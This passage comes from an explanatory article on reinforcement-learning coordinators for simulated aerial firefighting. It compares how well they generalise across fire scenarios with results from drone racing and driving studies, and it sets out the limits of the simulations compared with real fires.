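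The fleet's size is also only a likely explanation, since the researchers never varied it. Giving the aircraft larger tanks would be a simple test, because the coordinator's inputs would stay the same. Better tactics might help too. Meda Sheshadri, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Aerial Firefighting with Extended Operational Design Using Novel Strategies*, used the DLR simulator with aircraft of their own design. For the Palisades, they increased the fleet from four aircraft to eight to get better results. With that fleet, the fire burnt 3,644 hectares when the aircraft surrounded it gradually, but 83 when they built lines outwards from a road and then protected important places. The road tactic made little difference in the Pyrenees, and it was not among the coordinator's 17 options.

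### How much variety training needs

A coordinator can also fail on new fires in a familiar place. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained another Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always started at the same point. By the end of training, its average MoE was 0.895, compared with −0.008 for the version trained on varied starting points. Choosing by training score would have selected the coordinator that did worse on the varied test fires, where it averaged −0.069 and the other averaged 0.017.

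This casts doubt on the team's earlier result. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2025), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, used two tanker aircraft and started every fire at the same point. The coordinator averaged 0.911 over its last 1,000 training fires, compared with 0.755 for random tactics, but it might not have kept that lead if the fire had started elsewhere.

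A coordinator trained on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires did worse in both places than the one trained on them together. The Pyrenees training may have partly undone the Palisades training, though that wouldn't explain the lower score in the Pyrenees.

Drone racing provides stronger evidence, with many more unfamiliar courses and real flights. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on a changing set of generated tracks. When the return on a track stopped changing, the software replaced that track with a new one. A fixed reward threshold wouldn't have worked, because returns on different tracks aren't on the same scale. Similarly, an MoE of 0.5 would be poor in the Palisades scenario but excellent in the Pyrenees.

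The controller succeeded in 69.8% of simulated attempts on unseen tracks. Controllers trained on a single track never succeeded, and an earlier method that also varied the tracks reached 2.4%. Single-track controllers had largely memorised one flight path, and adding a gate along that path could make them crash. The general controller also completed all its real flights on four tracks it had not trained on. Unlike the firefighting coordinator, it lost some performance by being versatile, and was about 15% slower in simulation than a specialist for each track.

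Two training scenarios are far fewer than driving seems to need. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of maps used for self-play. Cars trained on 10 maps without any human driving data caused collisions in 42.8% of tests in simulated traffic that reacted to them. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000, but rose to 3.8% with 50,000.

### From the simulator to a real fire

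Çetinkaya and colleagues describe the mission as notional and the study as a proof of concept. The coordinator always knows exactly where the fire and aircraft are, and every aircraft follows its orders. The mission includes no smoke, radio delays, breakdowns or firefighters on the ground.

The simulated Palisades fire is also milder than Kalliatakis and colleagues' description of it. They describe strong winds driving the fire towards the city, but in normal weather the simulated wind blows at 2.6 to 5.4 metres per second, a gentle breeze at most. Containing 98% of these fires is therefore little evidence of how the aircraft would perform in the real disaster, especially as moderately worse weather lowered the best coordinator's score from 0.973 to 0.380.

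Nobody has tested the coordinator in the field, though other autonomous firefighting systems have reached that stage. In June 2026, finalists in an XPRIZE competition had to find and suppress fires in rural Alaska without human intervention.
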